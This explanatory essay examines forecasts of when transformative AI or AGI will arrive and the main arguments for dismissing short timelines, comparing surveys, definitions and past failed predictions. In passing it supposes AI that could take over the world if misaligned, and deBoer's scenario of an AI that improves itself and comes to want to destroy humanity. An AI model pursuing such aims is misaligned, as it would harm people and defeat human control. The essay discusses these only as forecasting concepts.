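# Short AI timelines: why they are dismissed and how to judge the disagreement

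## What is being predicted and how far apart the predictions are

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and government planners all use timelines, and they disagree widely. Some people expect AI to transform the world within a few years, some expect this to take decades, and some think industrial civilisation will break down first. People often dismiss the first view before offering an argument against it.

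People disagree partly over facts about the technology, and partly because they use one word for several different events or quote a single year from a forecast that covers a century.

### The events

The singularity is a period in which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can foresee the future beyond it. The British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come in 2045, a date derived from the long-run growth of computing power.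 Milder versions are still current. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) presents Vinge's text alongside a more qualified expectation from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI will speed up science and help people build better AI, which will speed up progress again.

Forecasters now mostly predict when AI will cross thresholds that an observer could, in principle, check. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work, but definitions vary considerably. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought in early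 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord mentions a February article in *Nature* which argued that the best existing models already qualify. Ord sets the bar somewhat higher but accepts that the point is debatable. Two people who agree on what present systems can do may therefore disagree about when AGI arrives, with one saying it is already here and the other expecting it in 2050.

High-level machine intelligence, a term from surveys of AI researchers, has a stricter meaning: machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes manual work, so software that outperformed every lawyer and programmer would not qualify if no robot could rewire a house. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher standard but leaves out manual work.

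A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human AI researchers working without AI. This is a narrower threshold, since it covers only one occupation. It matters to forecasters because Good's loop, if it exists, would depend on AI doing that work.

Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effects. It is AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Ord suggests that AI would qualify, for example, if it had doubled the global rate of technological progress, had made half of all people permanently unemployable, or could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend). Ord prefers to use this threshold for planning, arguing that most plans need to produce results before such changes arrive.

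Sarma and colleagues distinguish between technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. A laboratory might build a system that can do all office work, and firms might then spend years reorganising around it. A forecaster who expects the capability in 2028 and one who expects the economic upheaval in 2038 could therefore be predicting the same course of events.

The labels "short" and "long" also need defining, because their meaning has changed. A short timeline now means a substantial probability of transformative AI within about five years, and a long one means it will probably take more than about ten. Ord, drawing on an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, recalls that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant ten to twenty years, while a "long" one meant no AGI for at least thirty years, and possibly none this century. Over five years, the average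 forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fell from about 50 years until AGI to about five. With their current views, many of today's sceptics would have counted as enthusiasts in 2020.

### Reading a timeline

A full AGI timeline is a probability distribution over possible arrival dates, though most people name a single year when asked when AGI will arrive. Let *T* be the date AGI arrives and *F(t)* the probability that *T* falls on or before the date *t*. *F* starts near zero and rises with time. If the forecaster thinks AGI may never arrive, *F* levels off below 100%, and the remainder is the probability of "never".

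People usually quote one of these summaries of the distribution:

- The mode is the single most likely year, the one in which *F* rises most steeply.
- The median is the year in which *F* reaches 50%. The person thinks the event as likely to come by then as to come later or not at all.
- The 80% interval runs from the year in which *F* reaches 10% to the year in which it reaches 90%. One chance in ten lies before it and one in ten after it.

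AI timelines are usually skewed, with a median later than the mode. The event cannot happen in the past but could be very far off, so the distribution rises steeply and has a long tail to the right. In a symmetrical bell curve, the median and mode would be the same.

Ord illustrates this with the forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo held in early 2026. Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, and is among the best-known holders of short timelines. The forecast was for when AI would be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that AI would reach this level by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

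Ord also divides the same distribution by US presidential terms. The current term, which ends in January 2029, gets 28%, the next gets 35%, the one after that 13%, and all later terms together 24%. *F* is therefore 28% in January 2029, 63% in January 2033 and 76% in January 2037. Someone told only that the median is four years away would probably take that to mean three to five years. They would miss that Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to the following year and another 10% to dates more than 25 years away.

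The reception of Kokotajlo's best-known work shows how easily people confuse these summaries. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described one possible course of events in detail, and many media outlets reported the title as a precise prediction. In November 2025 the group added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their mode when they published it and that their medians were somewhat later.

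The distribution that Ord described is now out of date. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published a revised forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave only a 50% chance of that happening before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was an outside evaluator's estimate that AI is already speeding up development at one leading company.

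The revision also covers an event very close to the one in Ord's example. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's earlier distribution reached 10% during 2027 and 27% by the peak in 2028, so its figure for the end of 2027 was below even the bottom of the group's new range. A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027. It then moved later, before the latest evidence led the group to make its forecasts earlier again.

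### Forecasts with later dates

Ord's median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and could double the rate of scientific and technological progress. The 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred, with about a one in five chance that such AI arrives within the next five years. Ord argues that everyone's distribution should be wide because experts continue to disagree. Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as an example of someone with a long timeline. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a much shorter timeline in early 2025, saying that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly no later than 2030.

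Individual forecasters are self-selected, because people with striking views are the ones who publish them. A standing panel partly corrects for this. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question on AGI.

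The definition in that question required a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile human professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. Running it could cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same post gives a different definition, in which the system must beat *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The difference shows how hard it is to keep even one organisation's definition of AGI fixed.

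The wording of the question is more unusual than the definition. The institute asked panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then for the year in which they would expect this if it does happen. Because AGI has no clear boundary, a vote is a practical way to resolve the question. But it means that panellists are forecasting opinion rather than when AGI will exist. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035, followed by a decade of argument over whether it counts, might therefore give a later year.

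The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Reports that quote only "2050" leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100. Multiplying the experts' conditional figures by 0.8 gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. This conversion is rough because a group's median answers to two questions may not combine the way one person's answers would.

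Questions about what other panellists will say have already caused one misreading. An earlier question asked about which of several scenarios would best match the state of AI in 2030, and the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the "rapid" one. The institute's report at first gave this figure as a plain probability. It restored the original wording after criticism, which readers discussed under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel. An expert could answer "23%" while thinking that rapid progress has almost no chance, if they were sure that about a quarter of the panel would pick the rapid scenario and that this quarter would be wrong. The AGI question in the eighth wave does ask for a probability, so it avoids this problem, though the probability still concerns a vote.

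Another question in the same wave was about the size of AI's effects, on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts on average gave a 24% chance that AI will reach level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it will reach level 10. Together that is a 35% chance of a change at least as large as agriculture, and superforecasters gave just under 32%. These figures are averages and the AGI figures are medians, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, the panel seems a good deal closer to Ord on transformation than its AGI date would suggest. Either many panellists expect AI to transform the world before it meets the strict definition of AGI, or they had not reconciled their two answers.

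### What AI researchers said, and how the question changed the answer

The largest body of researcher opinion comes from surveys that AI Impacts, a research group, ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. Each respondent to a timing question gave three pairs, each consisting of a year and the probability that the event would happen by then. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

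The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues asked about human-level performance in two ways. One version asked about high-level machine intelligence and told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The combined forecast gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% year had been 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved thirteen years earlier in one year, after moving only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. The 2023 survey drew on six venues and the 2022 survey on two, but Grace and colleagues found that the wider pool had no notable effect on opinion. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both appeared between the two surveys.

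The other version was about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2116, compared with 2164 in the 2022 survey.

The 69-year gap between the predicted dates for tasks (2047) and occupations (2116) is very hard to defend. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues gave different versions of questions to random subsets of respondents, so the gap should reflect what people were asked more than who they were. The same pattern appeared in all three surveys.

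Grace and colleagues consider several possible causes but do not claim to know the right one. Only the "tasks" question told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted, so some people who got the "occupations" question may have allowed for wars or collapse. Those people had also first considered four jobs, from truck driver to surgeon, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Some may also have considered whether employers would adopt the technology, although both questions told them to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe the occupations figure as one that requires economic deployment.

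The forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied years ("how many years until a 50% chance?"). The others received fixed years and supplied probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). A person with a settled probability distribution over dates would give matching answers to both. For high-level machine intelligence, the fixed-probability group's forecast reached 50% in 17 years and the fixed-year group's in 34. Grace and colleagues gave the two forms equal weight, without knowing which is more accurate. Even 34 years is sooner than the 37 years in the earlier survey's combined forecast, so the shift since 2022 does not depend on which form is more accurate.

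*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) presents the raw answers before any curve-fitting, and they show the same thing more starkly.

| Question | Typical (median) answer for every task | Typical (median) answer for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years | 70 years |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

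Adamczewski then pools the tasks and occupations answers into one estimate, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The pooling is a judgement call, and Adamczewski claims only moderate confidence that it improves on separate figures. But it does correct for selective quotation, since by Adamczewski's count the earlier, tasks-based date has received far more publicity than the later one. The reanalysis also shows how widely the researchers disagreed. Their answers imply that a quarter of them would have given less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter more than 60%.

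These surveys are good evidence that researchers' expectations moved sharply after 2022, but weak evidence for any particular year, because rewording a question changes the answer by more than most of the disagreements that people cite the surveys to settle. They are also old, since respondents answered in the autumn of 2023. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the following years' results and found that most groups, including AI experts, had expected slower progress than occurred.

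### The spread side by side

| Source and date of forecast | Event | Forecast | Condition or special wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Range, not a single figure |
| Ord, early 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 | 80% interval of 3 to 100 years |
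| Erdil, as cited by Ord | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047 | Only if this happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050 | Only if this happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
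| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 | Feasibility, not adoption |

Differences in definition explain only part of this spread. The second row and the LEAP experts' row describe broadly similar events, but the AI Futures Project gives at least 35% to its event before 2028, while the LEAP panel gives something like 20% to its own by 2039. The AI Futures Project's event is, if anything, harder on ability, since it requires AI to beat top experts rather than the 90th percentile. The panel adds conditions on price, public availability and agreement, which might delay its date by some years. The panel also answered in the spring, before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change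 its forecast in November. Some panel members may since have changed their minds, but a gap this large would probably remain. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that people in the field with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often hold very different views.

### The collapse-centred view

Some people reject the choice between short and long timelines. On the collapse-centred view, ecological, resource or political breakdown will shape this century more than AI will, perhaps by stopping AI development. Advanced AI needs chip factories, large amounts of electricity and international supply chains, so a person who expects those to fail has little reason to care how quickly models improve. That person may still agree with AI researchers about AI itself. The "tasks" question in the AI Impacts survey assumed that science would continue undisturbed, so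 someone could answer "50% by 2047" and still expect machines never to reach that level. Someone who gave that answer but saw a 40% chance of a breakdown that halts AI before 2047 would put the overall probability at 0.6 × 50%, or 30%.

### Checking whether two people disagree

Whether two people name the same year doesn't show whether they hold the same view. Before they argue about the evidence, they can ask each other these questions.

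1. Do they mean the same event? Each should describe something an observer could check, and say whether it includes physical work, whether the AI must be affordable or on sale, and whether a demonstration in a laboratory is enough or the economy must have changed. If one of them means a superhuman AI researcher and the other means machines that can do every job, a gap of several years is what a single shared view would produce.

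2. Do they mean the same point of the distribution? "We could see this within five years" and "it will more likely take ten or twenty" are compatible statements, and Ord holds both. It helps to give each person the same two or three dates and ask for a probability at each, and then to ask for the years at which they would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The two forms of question drew very different dates from separate groups of researchers in the AI Impacts survey, so it is worth trying both on the same person. Someone whose two sets of answers conflict has not yet settled on a timeline.

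3. Do they assume the same conditions? A forecast may suppose that nobody deliberately slows AI down, that no war cuts off the supply of chips, or that science continues undisturbed. Suppose that one person gives a 60% chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, but puts the chance of a slowdown at one in three and the chance of the event in that case at 10%. The overall figure is then (2/3 × 60%) + (1/3 × 10%), or about 43%. Someone who says "43%, all things considered" agrees with the first person's bottom line, and the two may differ only about how likely governments and companies are to hold back.

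## The arguments for not taking near-term predictions seriously

Many people reject near-term forecasts of transformative AI as a class, without comparing probabilities. They usually give one of four reasons: such predictions have always failed, they are religious beliefs in technical language, companies promote them for money, or they depend on an event that nobody can specify. Each reason is a partly valid criticism of some people who make these predictions, but some reasons are much more relevant than others to when transformative AI will arrive.

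### The record of failed predictions

The best-known failed prediction comes from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date the sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. Either way, the deadline had passed by 1985. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had full human-level AI in mind, because Simon also expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as work in rough physical surroundings and face-to-face services. But that qualification is about who would do the work, so the prediction about what machines could do still failed. In 1957 Simon had also predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took forty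 years.

A more extravagant forecast is attributed to Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article's author, Brad Darrach, also exaggerated the abilities of a Stanford robot and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, an essay attacking belief in the singularity, nevertheless presents the quotation as genuine. Minsky's documented predictions were vaguer but also too optimistic. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

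I. J. Good's forecasts show the pattern that sceptics find most damning, in which the predicted event stays about equally far off as the years pass. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 his guess was roughly 1994, give or take ten years. Each guess put the event 16 to 24 years ahead.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) followed its thirty-year forecast with a complaint from the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the last thirty years. To keep the deadline from moving, Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." People sometimes list this forecast among the failures. The thirty years did run out in 2023, but the more specific range stays open until the end of 2030.

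"Always" overstates how often experts made such predictions. The earliest known survey, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Only 27% said within 20 years, while 42% said more than 50. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, because the field had learned from its early mistakes. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow problems. The database used in much of the later research contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992.

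*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used that database to test the record as a whole. The database held 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, 95 of which gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single date for human-level AI, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between these dates were common, but 34 of the 95 (36%) fell between 16 and 25 years after the forecast. The share was similar for the forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (21 of 62) and non-expert (13 of 33). Fifteen forecasts had already failed by 2012, and these had much the same spread. The paper concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from amateur ones, and current predictions from failed ones.

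The comparison between experts and amateurs turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data did not classify anyone as an expert or a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how people reached their predictions. Its "expert authority" label covered experts who gave no reasons and, it seems, amateurs who relied on experts. Good, Kurzweil and three other people appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error and blamed a misunderstanding about the coding. Armstrong then recounted the forecasts by the kind of person who made them, and Grace published the result:

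| Who made the forecast | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". Outsiders were the most pessimistic and AGI researchers the most optimistic. This may be because AGI researchers know more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. Every group except the outsiders still favored dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

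That preference is weaker evidence of a receding horizon than it looks. Muehlhauser calculated that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a version of the database came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. People who all say "20 years" in the same year are agreeing on a date, and the horizon recedes only if people keep saying it in different decades. Most of the forecasts also hadn't come due when Armstrong and Sotala examined them. The failed ones could hardly have included many long forecasts, since a prediction made in 1975 for 2040 could not have failed by 2012.

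Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, thought several popular complaints about AI forecasts were weak but still didn't trust the forecasts much. Grace found only a little reasoning behind them and concluded that most were probably gut reactions. Armstrong and Sotala give a good reason to distrust gut reactions here. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right, and people who forecast when human-level AI will arrive can do neither. A forecaster can do better by splitting the problem into parts or publishing interim predictions that others can check.

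### What a failed record implies

Suppose that a listener gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 9. A group of forecasters then announces that it is coming soon. By Bayes' rule, the listener should update like this:

odds after hearing "soon" = odds before × (chance they say "soon" if it is coming ÷ chance they say "soon" if it is not)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much the announcement is worth as evidence. Here is what three kinds of forecaster would do to the listener's 10%:

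| Chance of saying "soon" if AI is coming | Chance of saying "soon" if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |

A long record of false alarms suggests that the forecasters belong near the bottom row, in which case the listener should ignore them and go back to 10%. The record gives no reason to go below 10%, because that would require a likelihood ratio under 1, with forecasters *more* likely to say "soon" when AI is far away than when it is near. None of the studies of past forecasts shows that. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, combines the claim that people always say "ten years" with the claim that AI will never come at the end of *In the Year 9595*, a 2012 column for *Scientific American*: "we are 10 years away ... and always will be." But if people would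 say "ten years" whatever the truth, their saying it is not evidence that AI will come soon or that it never will.

The discount applies only to a forecaster's unsupported word. Any measurements or arguments the forecaster offers have to be judged separately, because the quality of a trend line depends on its data, not on who drew it. Decades of work without success are also evidence about how hard the problem is, and therefore about when it will be solved. That evidence belongs in the starting probability, and someone who has included it there shouldn't count it again as a reason to distrust forecasters.

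The real likelihood ratio for AI researchers is probably somewhat above 1. They did not say "soon" in every decade, and in the AI Impacts surveys their dates moved sharply earlier after 2022, so their forecasts do respond to events. But researchers can still misread those events, as the optimists of the 1960s did when they saw real programs play games and handle mathematical problems. More recently, experts have tended to underestimate progress. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, found that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most of them.

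In 1965, people would have learned most about AI's prospects from a critic who had examined its methods, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He argued that the AI techniques of the time would not lead to general intelligence. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged his work very prescient, even though the scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began, would have looked far more reliable at the time. Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's original report and also found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the day, so his being right about those techniques doesn't show that systems built differently will fail. A critic who wants to repeat his success has to study current methods as closely as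 he studied the old ones.

### The comparison with religion

Critics have called the singularity the "rapture of the nerds", after the Christian belief that God will carry the faithful to heaven before the end of the world. In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) works out the comparison in detail. He identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: people feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so they can live there. Writers of popular books on robotics and AI similarly resent the limits of the body, look forward to a virtual world of intelligent machines, and expect people to enter it by copying their minds into computers. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) trace these ideas mainly to the roboticist Hans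 Moravec and to Kurzweil. They also note that both the religious and the AI accounts describe a paradise on Earth before the final overthrow of the old order.

The comparison remains popular. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) draws on Geraci's work and places the fear that superintelligence will destroy humanity alongside lists of dates when people expected the world to end.

In the 2018 essay *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci argues that the resemblance does count against the forecasts, because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true and so there is little reason to believe the latest one. The strength of this argument depends on whether AI forecasts belong in the same category as revelations. Geraci concedes that they differ in an important way, because technological progress is measurable. Someone who plots computing speed at least has data, though Geraci adds that such extrapolations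 miss future surprises and economic limits.

We can test the resemblance to religion the same way we test testimony, by asking whether forecasts of transformative AI would look less religious if they were true. They probably would not. A technology that really could end disease or wipe out humanity would attract people with hopes of salvation and fears of doom, and they would describe it in the language they had. Nuclear war fits the popular idea of an apocalypse very well, and nuclear weapons are real. So the resemblance has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence about AI. It is better evidence of why some people believe the forecasts, and it gives a listener good reason to check for wishful thinking.

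Shermer becomes suspicious whenever a prophet places the biggest event in history within the prophet's own lifetime, and would like for once to hear a forecast for the year 2525 or 7510. Armstrong and Sotala tested a narrower version, the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the pattern did not hold. Selection may explain part of what Shermer noticed, since someone who expects AI in 2525 has little reason to write a book about it.

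The parallel also fits some forecasts much better than others. It closely fits Kurzweil's hopes for immortality, but it applies much less to a forecast that AI will outperform human AI researchers. That forecast doesn't promise anyone a new body, and observers could check it within a few years.

Critics who explain why they think the forecasts are wrong mostly give technical arguments. In *Singularity Schtick*, a blog post for *Scientific American* from about 2010, the science writer John Horgan calls belief in the singularity a "cult" and points out that intelligent believers don't make a doctrine true, any more than intelligent Catholics prove the resurrection. That is a fair reply to an appeal to authority, but his scepticism rests on a technical objection. Kurzweil had argued that reverse-engineering the brain was manageable because the compressed genome holds only about 50 million bytes,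 and Horgan replied that neuroscience and genetics kept finding deeper layers of complexity. This was a good objection to Kurzweil's route to AI, but it has less force now because today's leading systems came from training neural networks on huge amounts of data, without anyone first working out how the brain thinks. The *Popular Science* essay presents a similar argument from Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer and technologist, who held that researchers were building only better specialised systems and were not moving towards general AI at all. General-purpose language models have since weakened that claim too. Both objections can be tested against evidence, which makes them more useful than the comparison with religion.

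Bringsjord (2011), a summary of a paper by the logician Selmer Bringsjord and co-authors, makes a stricter version of the religious charge. It argues that belief in the singularity is "fideistic", meaning held on faith, without the rational argument or empirical evidence that science requires. If this is true of a particular believer, it is a serious criticism of that person's confidence, but a critic has to examine the person's reasons before making the charge.

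### Commercial interest

Companies that build AI gain from the belief that it will soon transform the economy, because the belief attracts investors, customers and staff. In 1982 the AI scientist Patrick Winston admitted to *Fortune* that when funding was scarce, researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Individuals can profit too. Horgan noted that Kurzweil had co-founded a company selling longevity supplements and helped set up a "Singularity University" whose courses cost up to $25,000. He wondered whether Kurzweil still believed his message or was only using it to sell products.

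Company heads such as Altman and Amodei have an incentive to predict short timelines, which is a good reason to discount what they say about dates. If an executive would say "soon" whether or not it was true, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is not evidence either way. Statements from ten executives with the same incentive would still have a combined ratio of 1. Their statements may still contain information, because they see unreleased systems, but outsiders need to check it against independent evidence.

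The argument about financial stakes does less to explain where the belief came from. Good and Vinge published their forecasts decades before today's AI companies existed. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews describes meeting a later group of believers in the summer of 2015, before OpenAI existed, at a conference of effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways to do good. Amanda Askell was then writing a doctorate in philosophy, and Buck Shlegeris was a software engineer at PayPal. Matthews, then a journalist, wrote an article warning that speculation about a non-existent technology was distracting the movement from helping the poor, a judgement he now calls plainly wrong. Askell later joined Anthropic, so in her case the interest in AI came before the financial stake.

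Matthews says that the people at the conference were open to AI becoming hugely important but didn't share a particular date, so their success doesn't vindicate anyone's five-year forecast. Matthews also isn't neutral, having since joined the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has funded work on AI risk for years. Researchers and charities that study the dangers of AI also depend on donors who think the subject is urgent.

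Some of the loudest warnings, however, would ruin the companies if governments acted on them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a ban on building more powerful AI of the current kind, which would make no sense as marketing. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that commercial interest can also lead people in the industry to play down the dangers, as tobacco and oil companies did with their own products, to avoid regulation, delay and liability. Companies therefore have an incentive to present AI as powerful, imminent and safe. Self-interest is a weaker explanation when an executive says that AI is imminent and dangerous, though calling AI dangerous can also advertise its power.

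Commercial interest is therefore a reason to trust particular forecasters less, in some cases hardly at all. It is not evidence against the forecast itself, since a company can profit from a true statement as easily as from a false one.

### The charge that it is not science

The writer Freddie deBoer argues in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event* that the singularity is not a scientific concept. He says nobody has set out criteria for recognising one, so nobody could show that a prediction of it was wrong. He adds that this vagueness is convenient for journalists who want readers, researchers who want grants and companies that want a higher share price. In 2009 a panel convened by the main American association of AI researchers also reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and a coming singularity.

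Muehlhauser's later work supports part of deBoer's complaint. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser could learn very little from past forecasting exercises, because forecasters had often worded their predictions too loosely to judge and had rarely stated how confident they were. Predictions of a singularity are also hard to check, because the future they describe is unforeseeable by definition.

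But forecasters can replace the vague event with milestones. Armstrong and colleagues recommend judging a prediction by the part that could prove false, even if its author had something grander in mind. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists tasks that forecasters have tried to date, such as folding laundry as well as the best humans, assembling any Lego set and writing Python code for standard sorting algorithms. Such predictions can be scored in practice. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus in 2019, and 69 of them had resolved unambiguously by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Some of the rest were not yet due, because the questions looked ahead from six months to more than six years.

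In his essay, Vinge wrote that if the singularity were never going to happen, computer hardware would stop improving at its usual pace in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of chip design. The test is loose, but it shows that even a speculative theory can have consequences that people can check before the event it predicts.

DeBoer also breaks the scenario into four steps. AI must become able to improve itself, reach superintelligence, acquire intentions of its own and then want to destroy humanity. If each step had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be only 24%. But a forecast of *when* powerful AI will arrive doesn't depend on the last two steps, which concern what the AI would want. AI might also transform the economy without improving itself, if people keep improving it. DeBoer's objection is therefore much stronger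 against a confident prediction of doom than against a short timeline.

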